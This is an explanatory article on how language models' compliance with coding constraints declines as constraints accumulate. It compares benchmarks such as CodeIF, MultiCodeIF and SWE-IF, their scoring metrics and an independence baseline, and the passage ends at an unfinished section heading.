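# How compliance with code constraints falls as constraints accumulate

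## Constraints on code and how compliance is scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write code from instructions in ordinary language. An instruction usually combines a task, for example adding up a list of prices, with constraints on the code, such as which libraries it may load, which error it must raise on bad input, and how its variables should be named. A model may meet each constraint most of the time but seldom meet all of them at once, and full compliance becomes rarer as a prompt or conversation accumulates constraints. How much rarer depends a good deal on how compliance is scored.

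### What a constraint is

A constraint is a stated requirement on the code beyond the basic task. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks, uses a similar definition that covers requirements on either the form of the code or its behaviour. One of its sample constraints bans any combination containing the number 7 from the output, and another requires a comment on each function.

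A small Python function illustrates the difference. The task is to write `total(prices)`, which returns the sum of a list of prices. Five constraints arrive in this order:

1. Return 0 for an empty list.
2. Raise `TypeError`, Python's error for a value of the wrong type, on non-numeric items.
3. Accept numeric strings such as `"3.5"`.
4. Use no imports, that is, load no libraries.
5. Annotate every parameter, that is, write its expected type in the function's header.

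Constraints 1 to 3 are functional. They concern how the program behaves on its inputs, so a caller could detect a violation just by passing in lists and looking at the results. Constraints 4 and 5 are non-functional, so a program can break both and still return the right answer for every list. Throughout this example, "non-numeric" means an item that Python cannot read as a number, such as `"abc"` or `None`. Constraints 2 and 3 are therefore compatible, because `"3.5"` counts as numeric even though it is a string.

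Some constraints do not fit neatly into either group. A limit on running time does not change the output, but anyone who runs the code on a long enough list will notice a breach. Other constraints have no counterpart in the example. MultiCodeIF, the benchmark presented in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), distinguishes 27 types of constraint and includes implicit ones, such as fitting in with surrounding code. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which edit files and run tools by themselves. Its constraints also cover the order of the agent's steps, the tools it uses and the logs it keeps. Compliance with these cannot be judged from the finished program alone.

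### One prompt or one turn at a time

Constraints accumulate in two ways. A user can put all of them in a single prompt, and the model writes the program once. Or the user can add them turn by turn (a turn is one message and the model's reply), and the model revises code it has already written.

*CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts all the constraints in a single prompt, with an average of 12.9 per task across 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++. MultiCodeIF also uses single prompts, but arranges them in a series in which each repeats the previous prompt with exactly one more constraint, up to four. *CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark, starts a conversation with the bare task, and each later message adds one instruction with its own test. Wen and colleagues use denser conversations, averaging about seven turns and 13 constraints per turn, in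 which later messages may replace old constraints as well as add new ones.

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions either in one prompt, with up to five listed after the task, or one per turn after a first implementation. They scored the final code in both cases. The constraints are the same in both versions, but in the turn-by-turn version the model also has its own earlier code to edit and a longer text to read.

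The number of turns is a poor measure of how many constraints have accumulated when some turns only give feedback. In MultiCodeIF's repair experiments, the model receives up to four follow-up messages naming the constraint its code broke, while the list of constraints stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' "dynamic" setting, a failed test triggers a feedback message, so the model may reach the eighth turn before it receives the eighth instruction.

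### Unit tests, static analysis and judge models

A checker takes the code and one constraint and returns pass or fail.

A unit test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. It suits functional constraints best, although a Python test can also read a function's annotations. When it gives a wrong score, the fault is typically in the test itself. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write pairs of instructions and tests. Two developers then checked the samples for vague wording, logical conflicts with the task, and tests that did not verify the instruction, and found that more than 55% needed refinement. For `total(prices)`, a weak test of constraint 2 might try only the item `None`. Code that simply calls `float()` on every item would pass, because `float(None)` raises `TypeError`. But that code breaks the constraint, because `float("abc")` raises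 `ValueError` instead. A test that used `"3.5"` as its bad item would wrongly fail every program that meets constraint 3.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Zhong and colleagues checked 30 non-functional instructions using Ruff (a linter, which flags breaches of coding rules), checks on the program's parsed structure, and searches for text patterns. Such checks take little compute and produce the same result every time. They typically err by matching the code's form and missing its effect, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge rare false positives and false negatives in complex cases. A text search for the word "import" would wrongly fail a program containing the comment `# no import needed`. A check that looks only for import statements would miss `__import__("math")`, which loads a library through a function call.

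The remaining option is a judge, a second language model that reads the code and the constraint and answers yes or no. Benchmarks use a judge where no simple rule exists. MultiCodeIF checks 16 of its 27 constraint types by rule and uses GPT-4-Turbo for the other 11, which include code quality and the choice of algorithm. Gunnu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini (2024) to judge every constraint and the correctness of the code, although the same model had also generated new constraints for the tasks.

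LLM judges often reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models task descriptions, each with a program known to be correct or faulty, and asked whether the program met the requirement. With a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) each rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, and accepted only 2.44% of the faulty ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o rejected 73.2% of the correct solutions. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections. In 48.2% of them, the model alleged a flaw in the logic, often without a checkable counterexample, and in 14.1% it cited a requirement that the task did not contain. For example, a judge might fail `total(prices)` for accepting negative prices when the task does not prohibit them.

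These judges had to rule on a whole task at once, and narrower questions seem to help. Yan and colleagues split their instructions into atomic constraints and found a correlation of 0.87 between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and human annotators on 150 samples, against 0.85 among the humans. But a judge that is uniformly too strict can still correlate well with humans, so the agreement rates that Wen and colleagues report are easier to interpret. Their judge, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) that can inspect the project, agreed with human assessors on 92.4% of sampled constraint checks, and their scripts agreed on 92.1%.

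Even 92% accuracy per verdict is a problem for any score that requires every constraint to pass. If errors were independent, all 13 verdicts in a typical turn would be right only about a third of the time (0.92^13 ≈ 0.34). False passes and false failures can partly cancel out in an average over constraints, but when every constraint must pass, a single false failure causes a fully compliant output to be scored as non-compliant.

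### Scoring one output

Let *k* be the number of constraints, and let *r<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if the code meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Two scores follow:

$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{full-compliance rate} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

For a single output, the full-compliance rate is either 0 or 1. Benchmarks usually average both scores over their tasks. This gives every task equal weight, so one constraint in a task with two constraints counts ten times as much as one in a task with twenty.

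Suppose a model produces this:

```python
def total(prices) -> float:
    result = 0
    for item in prices:
        result += float(item)
    return result
```

| Constraint | Kind | Suitable checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Return 0 for an empty list | functional | unit test | met |
| 2. `TypeError` on non-numeric items | functional | unit test | broken: `"abc"` raises `ValueError` |
| 3. Accept numeric strings | functional | unit test | met |
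| 4. No imports | non-functional | static analysis | met |
| 5. Annotate every parameter | non-functional | static analysis | broken: only the return value has a type |

Three of five constraints hold. The per-constraint rate is 0.6 and the full-compliance rate is 0.

Yan and colleagues report both scores for CodeIF, under the names soft satisfaction rate (SSR) and completely satisfaction rate (CSR), and add two more. Their rigorous satisfaction rate (RSR) is for constraints that depend on others: a constraint earns credit only if the code also meets its prerequisites. With *D<sub>j</sub>* as the set of prerequisites of constraint *j*,

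$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(r_j \prod_{i \in D_j} r_i\Big)$$

One could treat constraint 3 as an exception to the type check in constraint 2, which would make it dependent on constraint 2. Constraint 3 would then lose its credit, only constraints 1 and 4 would count, and the RSR would be 2/5, or 0.4. Someone has to decide which constraints depend on others, and in CodeIF a language model constructed the dependencies.

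The consistent continuity satisfaction rate (CCSR) is *L*/*k*, where *L* is the length of the longest unbroken run of met constraints. Here the longest run is constraints 3 and 4, so the CCSR is also 0.4. The score depends on the order of the list. If constraints 1 and 5 were swapped, the same code would have a run of three and a CCSR of 0.6.

Other scores bring in the basic task or a round of repair. The C2A score of Gunnu and colleagues is the share of outputs that are both functionally correct and fully compliant; the function above adds up ordinary price lists correctly and still scores 0. Zhong and colleagues measure what added instructions cost in functional correctness. If *S*<sub>0</sub> is the score on the task's own unit tests without added instructions and *S<sub>k</sub>* the score with *k* of them, functional regression is

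$$FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

This loss is relative, so a fall in the pass rate from 50% to 45% is a regression of 10%, not 5%. MultiCodeIF's IFRepair@*k* is the full-compliance rate after *k* rounds of feedback, not *k* constraints.

### Two meanings of CSR

The same abbreviation stands for different quantities in different papers.

| Benchmark | Source | Per-constraint rate | Full-compliance rate |
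|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF | Yan and colleagues | SSR | CSR, "Completely Satisfaction Rate" |
| CIFE | Gunnu and colleagues | SSR | CSR, "Constraint Satisfaction Rate" |
| MultiCodeIF | *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* | SSR | HSR, "Hard Satisfaction Rate" |
| SWE-IF | Zhong and colleagues | instruction-level IF | task-level IF |
| MTAC-IFBench | Wen and colleagues | CSR, "Constraint Success Rate" | C-ISR |

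CIFE's CSR corresponds to the C-ISR on MTAC-IFBench, not to the score called CSR there. GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, has a C-ISR of 12.7%, on much longer tasks with more constraints than CIFE's. Its CSR on MTAC-IFBench is 80.4%, while strong models from 2025 and earlier have CSRs between 39% and 66% on CIFE. Treating the two CSRs as the same measure would therefore suggest a large advance.

### Scoring a conversation

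When constraints arrive over several turns, each version of the code needs a score against the newest instruction and against the older ones. Wang and colleagues use three measures for this. Let *s<sub>j,t</sub>* be 1 if the code written at turn *t* meets the instruction given at turn *j*, and 0 otherwise. Instruction accuracy (IA) considers only the newest instruction, and conversation accuracy (CA) all instructions so far:

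$$IA_t = s_{t,t} \qquad\qquad CA_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} s_{j,t}$$

The forgetting ratio (IFR) tracks losses. If *M<sub>t</sub>* is the set of instructions that the code met at some turn before *t*, counting from the turn at which the user gave them, then

$$IFR_t = \frac{\left|\{\,j \in M_t : s_{j,t} = 0\,\}\right|}{|M_t|}$$

Suppose the faulty `total(prices)` is the result of a five-turn conversation. The first message contains the task and constraint 1, and each later message adds the next constraint. At turn 2, the model writes a proper type check. At turn 3, it replaces the check with `float(item)`, which accepts numeric strings and so breaks constraint 2. Turn 4 needs no change. At turn 5, the model annotates the return value but not the parameter.

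| Turn | Constraints met | IA | CA | IFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | undefined |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

IA is perfect at turn 3, even though the older constraint is lost at that turn. IFR halves between turns 3 and 5 because IFR's denominator grows with each newly met constraint, although the lost constraint is still unmet. The name IFR is also somewhat misleading, because the metric counts every loss whatever its cause. In this conversation, constraint 2 is lost because new code overwrote the old check, which need not involve forgetting in the ordinary sense.

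Some published CA values do not fit the formula. In the fixed-order conversations of Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) has an IA of 55.0% and a CA of 0.0% at the eighth turn of the tasks that draw on other code in the same file. Under the formula, code that meets the newest of eight instructions has a CA of at least one eighth, so with an IA of 55.0% the average CA could not be below about 6.9%. The published values seem to be the share of tasks whose code passes every test so far. By that stricter measure, `total(prices)` scores 1 at turns 1 and 2 and 0 from turn 3 onwards.

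## Adding more constraints to one prompt

A direct way to measure this effect is to add constraints to one task's prompt step by step and score the model's output at each step. In published results, full compliance falls steeply as the list of constraints grows, but the compliance rate for the same model and list length varies widely from one study to another.

### From one constraint to four

MultiCodeIF builds its series of prompts with language models. For level L1, GPT-4-Turbo (2023) extracts the programming concepts from a piece of open-source code and writes a new task with exactly one constraint. Human reviewers then check the tasks for correctness and clarity. For L2, a GPT-4 model receives the L1 prompt, the type of constraint to add and some worked examples, and rewrites the prompt with one more constraint. Repeating this step produces L3 and L4. A series made from the benchmark's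 sample constraints might first require a stack, then the use of its `pop()` and `top()` operations, and then a limit of 100 elements.

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* gives multi-level results for one category of constraint, data structures. These constraints concern the kind of structure, its size or the operations on it. Rule-based checks test all of them by parsing the code, so the scores do not depend on a judge model. The scores also do not measure whether the program does its basic task. Each model wrote one program per prompt.

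| Model | L1, both rates | Per-constraint L2 | L3 | L4 | Full compliance L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 54.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 26.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 50.3% | 51.8% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 55.2% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 23.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (September 2024) | 44.8% | 42.7% | 41.6% | 35.5% | 30.9% | 20.6% | 13.9% |
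| Qwen3-1.7B (April 2025) | 41.8% | 36.1% | 38.6% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 16.4% | 10.9% |

With one constraint, the share of individual constraints met and the share of programs that meet every constraint are the same by definition. At L4, GPT-4o meets 42.4% of individual constraints but satisfies all four in only 18.8% of programs. The next section covers how much of that gap comes from the stricter score.

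The paper's abstract reports that compliance drops from 54.5% to 18.8% with multiple constraints, but it doesn't name a model or a category. These figures are GPT-4o's full-compliance rates on data structures. The average over all five models falls from 49.3% to 15.7%. Data structures are one of the harder categories. GPT-4o complies 78.3% of the time with a single constraint on the programming language, its version or its libraries, so a series built from such constraints would probably start much higher.

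Claude's per-constraint rate rises from 50.3% at L1 to 51.8% at L2. The paper's explanation is that an extra constraint can make a vague task clearer, guiding the model towards a suitable program. This is plausible, because naming the required operations clarifies the intended structure, but a rise of 1.5 points is weak evidence for it. The published percentages are all consistent with 165 tasks per level (90 of 165 is 54.5%, and 31 of 165 is 18.8%), and at that sample size the L1 rate alone has a standard error of about 4 points. Qwen3-1.7B shows a similar rise between L2 and L3. Claude's full-compliance rate falls at every step.

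The paper also observes that the models converge at L4 and takes this as a sign that they share limits. The gap between the best and worst full-compliance rates does shrink, from 13.4 percentage points at L1 to 9.7 at L4, but the relative difference grows. The best model's rate is 1.3 times the worst's at L1 and 1.9 times at L4.

### One to five style rules on the same task

SWE-IF, originally titled *Vibe Checker*, varies the number of constraints on a much larger set of tasks. Zhong and colleagues derived most of its instructions from Ruff's rules. One instruction limits lines to a set length, such as 79 characters, another limits each function to a few branches, and a third requires docstrings (descriptions inside the code) in a particular format. They dropped any candidate instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness, so models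 often break the remaining rules.

The tasks are 1,140 practical programming problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each task, Claude Opus 4 (2025) went through the 30 instructions in random order and selected five that were relevant and did not conflict. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 selections and found no irrelevant or conflicting instructions. Because the order is random, the instructions in a list of five should be no harder, on average, than those in a list of one. MultiCodeIF lacks this safeguard because a model wrote its later constraints to fit the earlier ones.

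The table gives results for seven of the 31 models on the BigCodeBench tasks, with all rules in a single prompt. The last column gives functional regression, the relative loss of correctness on the basic task.

| Model | Full compliance, 1 rule | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Per-constraint, 5 rules | Functional regression, 5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 77.5% | 55.0% | 39.6% | 27.6% | 20.8% | 73.4% | 3.3% |
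| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 81.4% | 59.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 28.2% | 77.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 82.9% | 67.6% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 34.4% | 81.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 80.6% | 59.7% | 43.0% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 74.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 80.3% | 56.9% | 39.9% | 27.5% | 22.3% | 74.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 84.9% | 67.2% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 35.3% | 81.3% | 0.5% |
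| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 88.8% | 76.3% | 64.2% | 53.0% | 46.8% | 85.6% | −2.1% |

Claude Opus 4 scores highest of the 31 models with five rules, but it still breaks at least one of them in more than half of its programs. GPT-5's per-constraint rate falls only from 82.9% with one rule to 81.8% with five, while its full-compliance rate falls by 48.5 points. Zhong and colleagues describe the decline in full compliance as exponential, reasoning that each added rule multiplies the chance of full success by a number below one.

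On the contest problems, most models start and end lower. GPT-4o falls from 60.9% with one rule to 10.0% with five, and Claude Opus 4 from 78.9% to 35.2%. GPT-5 is an exception, falling from 82.2% to 41.0%, the best five-rule result on these problems.

A rule's place in the list has a small effect. With five rules in one prompt, the 31 models on average met the first rule in 76% of the BigCodeBench tasks, the third in 72% and the fifth in 74%. Because the rules appeared in random order, their content can't be the main reason for these differences. A similar dip, called "lost in the middle", occurs in experiments with very long texts, but these prompts contain only a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models read). GPT-4o met the first rule 78.8% of the time and the third 71.4%, whereas GPT-5 stayed between 81% and 83% at every position. On the contest problems the dip disappeared,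 although the models still met the first rule slightly more often on average. When the rules arrived one per turn, the models met the last one most often.

### Longer lists in CodeIF and CIFE

CodeIF's prompts contain more constraints than those of MultiCodeIF or SWE-IF, but its comparison of shorter and longer lists is less controlled. Yan and colleagues divide the benchmark into an Easy set, averaging 12.0 constraints per task, and a Hard set, averaging 13.8. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) complied fully on 44.1% of the Easy tasks and 32.5% of the Hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) fell from 52.5% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) from 46.8% to 35.9%. Their per-constraint compliance rates also fell, by 9.0, 11.5 and 5.3 points respectively. An average of fewer than two extra constraints is unlikely to account for all of these drops. The two sets contain different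 tasks, and the Hard lists are by design more intricate as well as longer.

CodeIF also shows that the two compliance rates can rank models differently. Over all 1,200 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 met 82.1% of constraints and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 72.7%, but Claude complied fully on 44.4% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3 on 41.4%, so Claude's violations must have been concentrated in fewer programs. Violations of naming rules and prohibitions stand out among those Yan and colleagues found across models. For example, models told to avoid `if` statements often used them.

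Gunnu and colleagues plot how often four models meet every constraint in a CIFE task against the number of constraints, which averages seven per task. They describe a steep decline for DeepSeek-Coder-33B (2023), a downward trend for GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (both 2024), and a higher, more sustained rate for o3-mini (January 2025), which was trained to reason at length before answering. They do not state the size of these declines. Overall, o3-mini complied fully on 84.0% of tasks, GPT-4o on 65.6%, the Llama model on 58.6% and DeepSeek-Coder-33B on 35.8%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 39% to 66% for strict compliance, which excludes o3-mini and the four weakest of the 14 models.

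GPT-4o appears in all four benchmarks, though not always in the same version:

| Benchmark | Constraints per prompt | Checker | Per-constraint rate | Full-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCodeIF, L4 data structures | 4 | rules | 42.4% | 18.8% |
| SWE-IF, BigCodeBench tasks | 5 | static analysis | 73.4% | 20.8% |
| SWE-IF, LiveCodeBench tasks | 5 | static analysis | 61.9% | 10.0% |
| CIFE | 7 on average | GPT-4o-mini | 92.4% | 65.6% |
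| CodeIF | 12.9 on average | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 38.3% |

GPT-4o complies fully more than three times as often with about seven CIFE constraints as with four MultiCodeIF constraints. The selection of constraints probably explains much of this difference. MultiCodeIF's multi-level tasks draw on categories that models find difficult, and SWE-IF leaves out rules that a strong model usually follows. CIFE has no comparable filter. Full compliance is higher on the two benchmarks scored by a judge model than on the two scored by fixed rules, but the constraints also differ, so the table cannot show whether the judges were lenient. A statement such as "GPT-4o can follow seven constraints" means little unless it names the benchmark.

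### Loss of functional correctness

Programs that obey every constraint can still fail at the task. On CIFE, 65.6% of GPT-4o's programs are fully compliant, but only 47.9% are both compliant and correct, so about a quarter of the compliant programs contain a functional fault. For o3-mini, the figures are 84.0% and 72.0%. Gunnu and colleagues did not run the same tasks without constraints, so their results do not show whether the constraints caused the faults.

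SWE-IF adds only non-functional instructions, yet the average model passes about 2.5% fewer BigCodeBench tasks with one added rule and 5.9% fewer with five. On the contest problems, the average drop with five rules is 6.6%. These percentages are relative to the original pass rate. GPT-5's 1.9% drop on BigCodeBench is about ten of 1,140 tasks, and its 6.8% drop on the contest problems lowers its pass rate from 71.5% to 66.6%.

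Zhong and colleagues state that correctness falls for all models, but their detailed results include exceptions when all the rules are in one prompt. Claude Opus 4 passed slightly more BigCodeBench tasks with five rules than with none. GPT-4o mini's (2024) pass rate on the contest problems rose by about 13% in relative terms, from a low base of 22.3%.

Some of the measured loss may come from the tests. One instruction requires the model to replace Python's built-in `open()` with the newer `pathlib` library. According to the notes on that instruction, some test environments substitute a fake `open()` for the real one, so code that uses `pathlib` looks for a file that does not exist. The program then fails its test because it followed the instruction. Library rules make up only 2.2% of the instructions on the BigCodeBench tasks, so this problem can explain only a small part of the average loss.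 Other rules require changes to the logic. A limit of two branches per function, for example, can force a model to split up a working function, which can introduce errors.

### Agents under structural constraints

The losses are much larger when coding agents build a whole application and the constraints govern its structure. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, gave agents the specification of a web backend, the server-side part of a web application. The backend had to handle articles, comments, users, profiles and tags through 19 operations, and this specification stayed the same throughout. At the baseline, L0, the prompt fixed only the web framework, the library that receives and answers requests. Up to three further constraints came on top:

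- **Architecture:** the code must be divided into four layers, each in its own directory, with dependencies in one direction only.
- **Database:** the program must store its data in PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- **Object-relational mapper (ORM):** the program must access the database through a specified library that translates between program objects and database rows.

L1 adds one of these, L2 two and L3 all three. The possible combinations across eight frameworks make 80 tasks. The same 291 assertions test each running backend from outside, and separate static checks determine whether the code has the required structure. The main score is the share of assertions that pass, so "constraint decay" mainly refers to a loss of working behaviour as constraints accumulate. The stricter score, complete success, requires every assertion and every structural check to pass.

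Each model worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal program that lets it run shell commands, or OpenHands, a larger program with dedicated editing and search tools. The table shows the eight combinations of model and program that passed more than half of the assertions at L0.

| Model | Agent | Assertions passed, L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Complete success, L0 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
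| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026) | Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 4.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (2026) | Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
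| Kimi-K2.5 (2026) | Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% |

On average these combinations lose 30 points between L0 and L3. Qwen3-235B (2025), which passed fewer than a third of the assertions even at L0, falls below 3% at L3 with both agents. The agent's effect on the size of the loss varies by model. OpenHands roughly halves the loss for GPT-5-mini and MiniMax-M2.5 but slightly increases it for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

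The decline is less regular for individual models. To save money, Dente and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 on only 16 tasks, four per level, with three attempts at each, so each of these models' complete success rates at a given level rests on 12 attempts. GPT-5.2 succeeded completely in none of its attempts at L2 and three at L3, while Kimi-K2.5 went from one to four. L2 and L3 differ only in the ORM requirement in this smaller set, so either the extra constraint helped these two models or the result is noise. The smaller set does seem representative for averages, because assertion rates on the 16 tasks correlated at 0.98 with those on the full set for the models that ran on all 80 tasks.

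Compliance also depends on the kind of constraint. In the 16-task set, L1 adds only the layered architecture. MiniMax-M2.5 passed slightly more assertions with that requirement than without it, whereas GPT-5.2 lost 29 points. A database requirement adds programming work as well as restricting the program's form, because the agent must create the tables at startup and write correct queries for every operation. Defects in this data layer, mainly wrong queries and ORM errors at run time, account for about 45% of the logic failures that Dente and colleagues analysed. Part of the decline from L0 to L3 may therefore reflect this extra work, which a limit on line length would not add. Agents also did better with Flask, which leaves most decisions explicit in the code, than with FastAPI or Django, which rely more on conventions.

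### Newer models

SWE-IF tests several model generations on identical tasks. On BigCodeBench, GPT-4o's full-compliance rate with five rules is 27% of its rate with one rule. The figure is 35% for GPT-4.1 and 41% for GPT-5. Among the Claude Sonnet models, it dips from 30% for version 3.5 to 28% for version 3.7, then rises to 42% for Sonnet 4. The drop from one rule to five thus became smaller between 2024 and 2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 still complied fully less than half as often with five rules as with one.

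Reasoning may have helped some models comply. The 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 model (2025) complied fully on 39.3% of CIFE tasks without reasoning and on 44.9% with it. Few comparisons in these benchmarks isolate the effect of reasoning this well, because most of the models also differ in size and other aspects of their training.

The evidence for 2026 models is thinner. In the backend experiment, GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 each lost about 30 points with Mini-SWE-Agent, while GPT-5-mini lost 28 from a much lower start. Dente and colleagues tested no 2024 models, and the newest models they tested date from early 2026, so the experiment cannot show whether the fall has continued to shrink.

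## Separating lost compliance from stricter scoring and harder constraints

A full-compliance rate falls as the list of constraints grows even if the model follows each constraint as well as before, because a longer list gives every program more ways to fail. The rate can also fall because the later constraints are harder than the first. Accumulation itself reduces compliance only if some of the fall remains after accounting for both effects.

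### The independence baseline

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of meeting each constraint, and meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The probability of meeting two constraints is then *p* × *p*, and each further constraint multiplies the result by *p* again:

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ constraints met}) = p^k$$

With *p* = 0.9, a model complies fully 90% of the time with one constraint, 81% with two, 59% with the five in `total(prices)` and 35% with ten, although its per-constraint rate stays at 90%. With 80 constraints, even a model that met each one 95% of the time would comply fully in fewer than 2% of answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Eliav in which five models produced practically no violation-free answers once a prompt contained 80 rules.

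The SWE-IF results of Zhong and colleagues are close to this baseline. The expected rates below and the ratios further on are calculated from published figures and do not appear in the papers.

| Model, BigCodeBench tasks | Per-constraint rate, 1 rule | Per-constraint rate, 5 rules | Expected full compliance at the 1-rule rate | Expected at the 5-rule rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 77.5% | 73.4% | 28.0% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
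| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 82.9% | 81.8% | 39.2% | 36.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 88.8% | 85.6% | 55.2% | 46.0% | 46.8% |

GPT-5's score drops 48.5 points between one constraint and five, and it would lose about 44 of those points even if it followed each constraint as well as it follows a single one. The same is true of 50 of the 57 points GPT-4o loses and 34 of the 42 Claude Opus 4 loses. Stricter scoring thus accounts for 80% to 90% of the drop in these models, while the rate at which they follow each constraint falls by only 1 to 4 points.

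*ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for agents that modify existing code repositories, also shows this kind of gap in 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Cline agent, met 70.1% of the single-requirement items on its checklists but passed the whole checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. An agent with a 70.1% chance of meeting each of five independent items would meet all five about 17% of the time, so the gap alone isn't evidence that the agent has trouble combining requirements.

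### Clustered successes in MultiCodeIF

In MultiCodeIF, full compliance is higher than the independence baseline. At L4, with four data-structure constraints, GPT-4o (2024) has a per-constraint rate of 42.4%. If it met each constraint independently, full compliance would be 0.424<sup>4</sup>, or about 3.2% (five of the 165 programs). The observed rate is 18.8%, or 31 programs, so the successes must be concentrated in the same programs. Programs that broke at least one constraint met an average of only 1.2 of the four.

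One likely reason is that the constraints depend on each other. A program that never creates the required stack can hardly use the stack's operations or limit its size. Differences between tasks would also make successes cluster. Suppose GPT-4o met every constraint in 18% of the tasks, and in the rest met each constraint independently 30% of the time. Its per-constraint rate would be 42.6% and its full-compliance rate 18.7%, almost exactly as observed. Clustering alone therefore doesn't show that meeting one constraint helps the model meet the next.

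### The ratio between successive levels

If *F<sub>k</sub>* is the full-compliance rate with *k* constraints, the ratio *F<sub>k</sub>*/*F<sub>k−1</sub>* is the share of full compliance that remains after adding one more constraint. Under the independence baseline, this ratio is always *p*. It would fall if the penalty grew with each added constraint. For example, if the per-constraint rate fell from 90% to 85%, 80% and 75% as the number of constraints rose from one to four, the ratios would be 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62.

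| Benchmark and model | 1 to 2 constraints | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCodeIF, GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.72 | – |
| MultiCodeIF, DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | – |
| MultiCodeIF, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | – |
| SWE-IF, GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SWE-IF, GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

None of these series falls steadily. Each added constraint removes roughly the same share of the remaining full compliance, with no sign that this share grows as constraints accumulate.

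The MultiCodeIF ratios are too noisy to rule out such a penalty. With 165 tasks per level, the last ratio for GPT-4o has a standard error of roughly 0.15 if one treats the levels as separate samples. The model also writes a new program at each level instead of extending the previous one, so the L3 program may break a constraint that the L2 program met. An easy new constraint can therefore hide losses among the old ones.

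Because compliance clusters by task, programs that meet the first three constraints come disproportionately from easy tasks, where they are likely to meet the fourth too. Without any penalty, the ratio should therefore rise as the list grows, so a flat ratio could mean there is a modest penalty. Clustering matters less for SWE-IF, where full compliance is close to the independence baseline.

### Harder constraints later in the list

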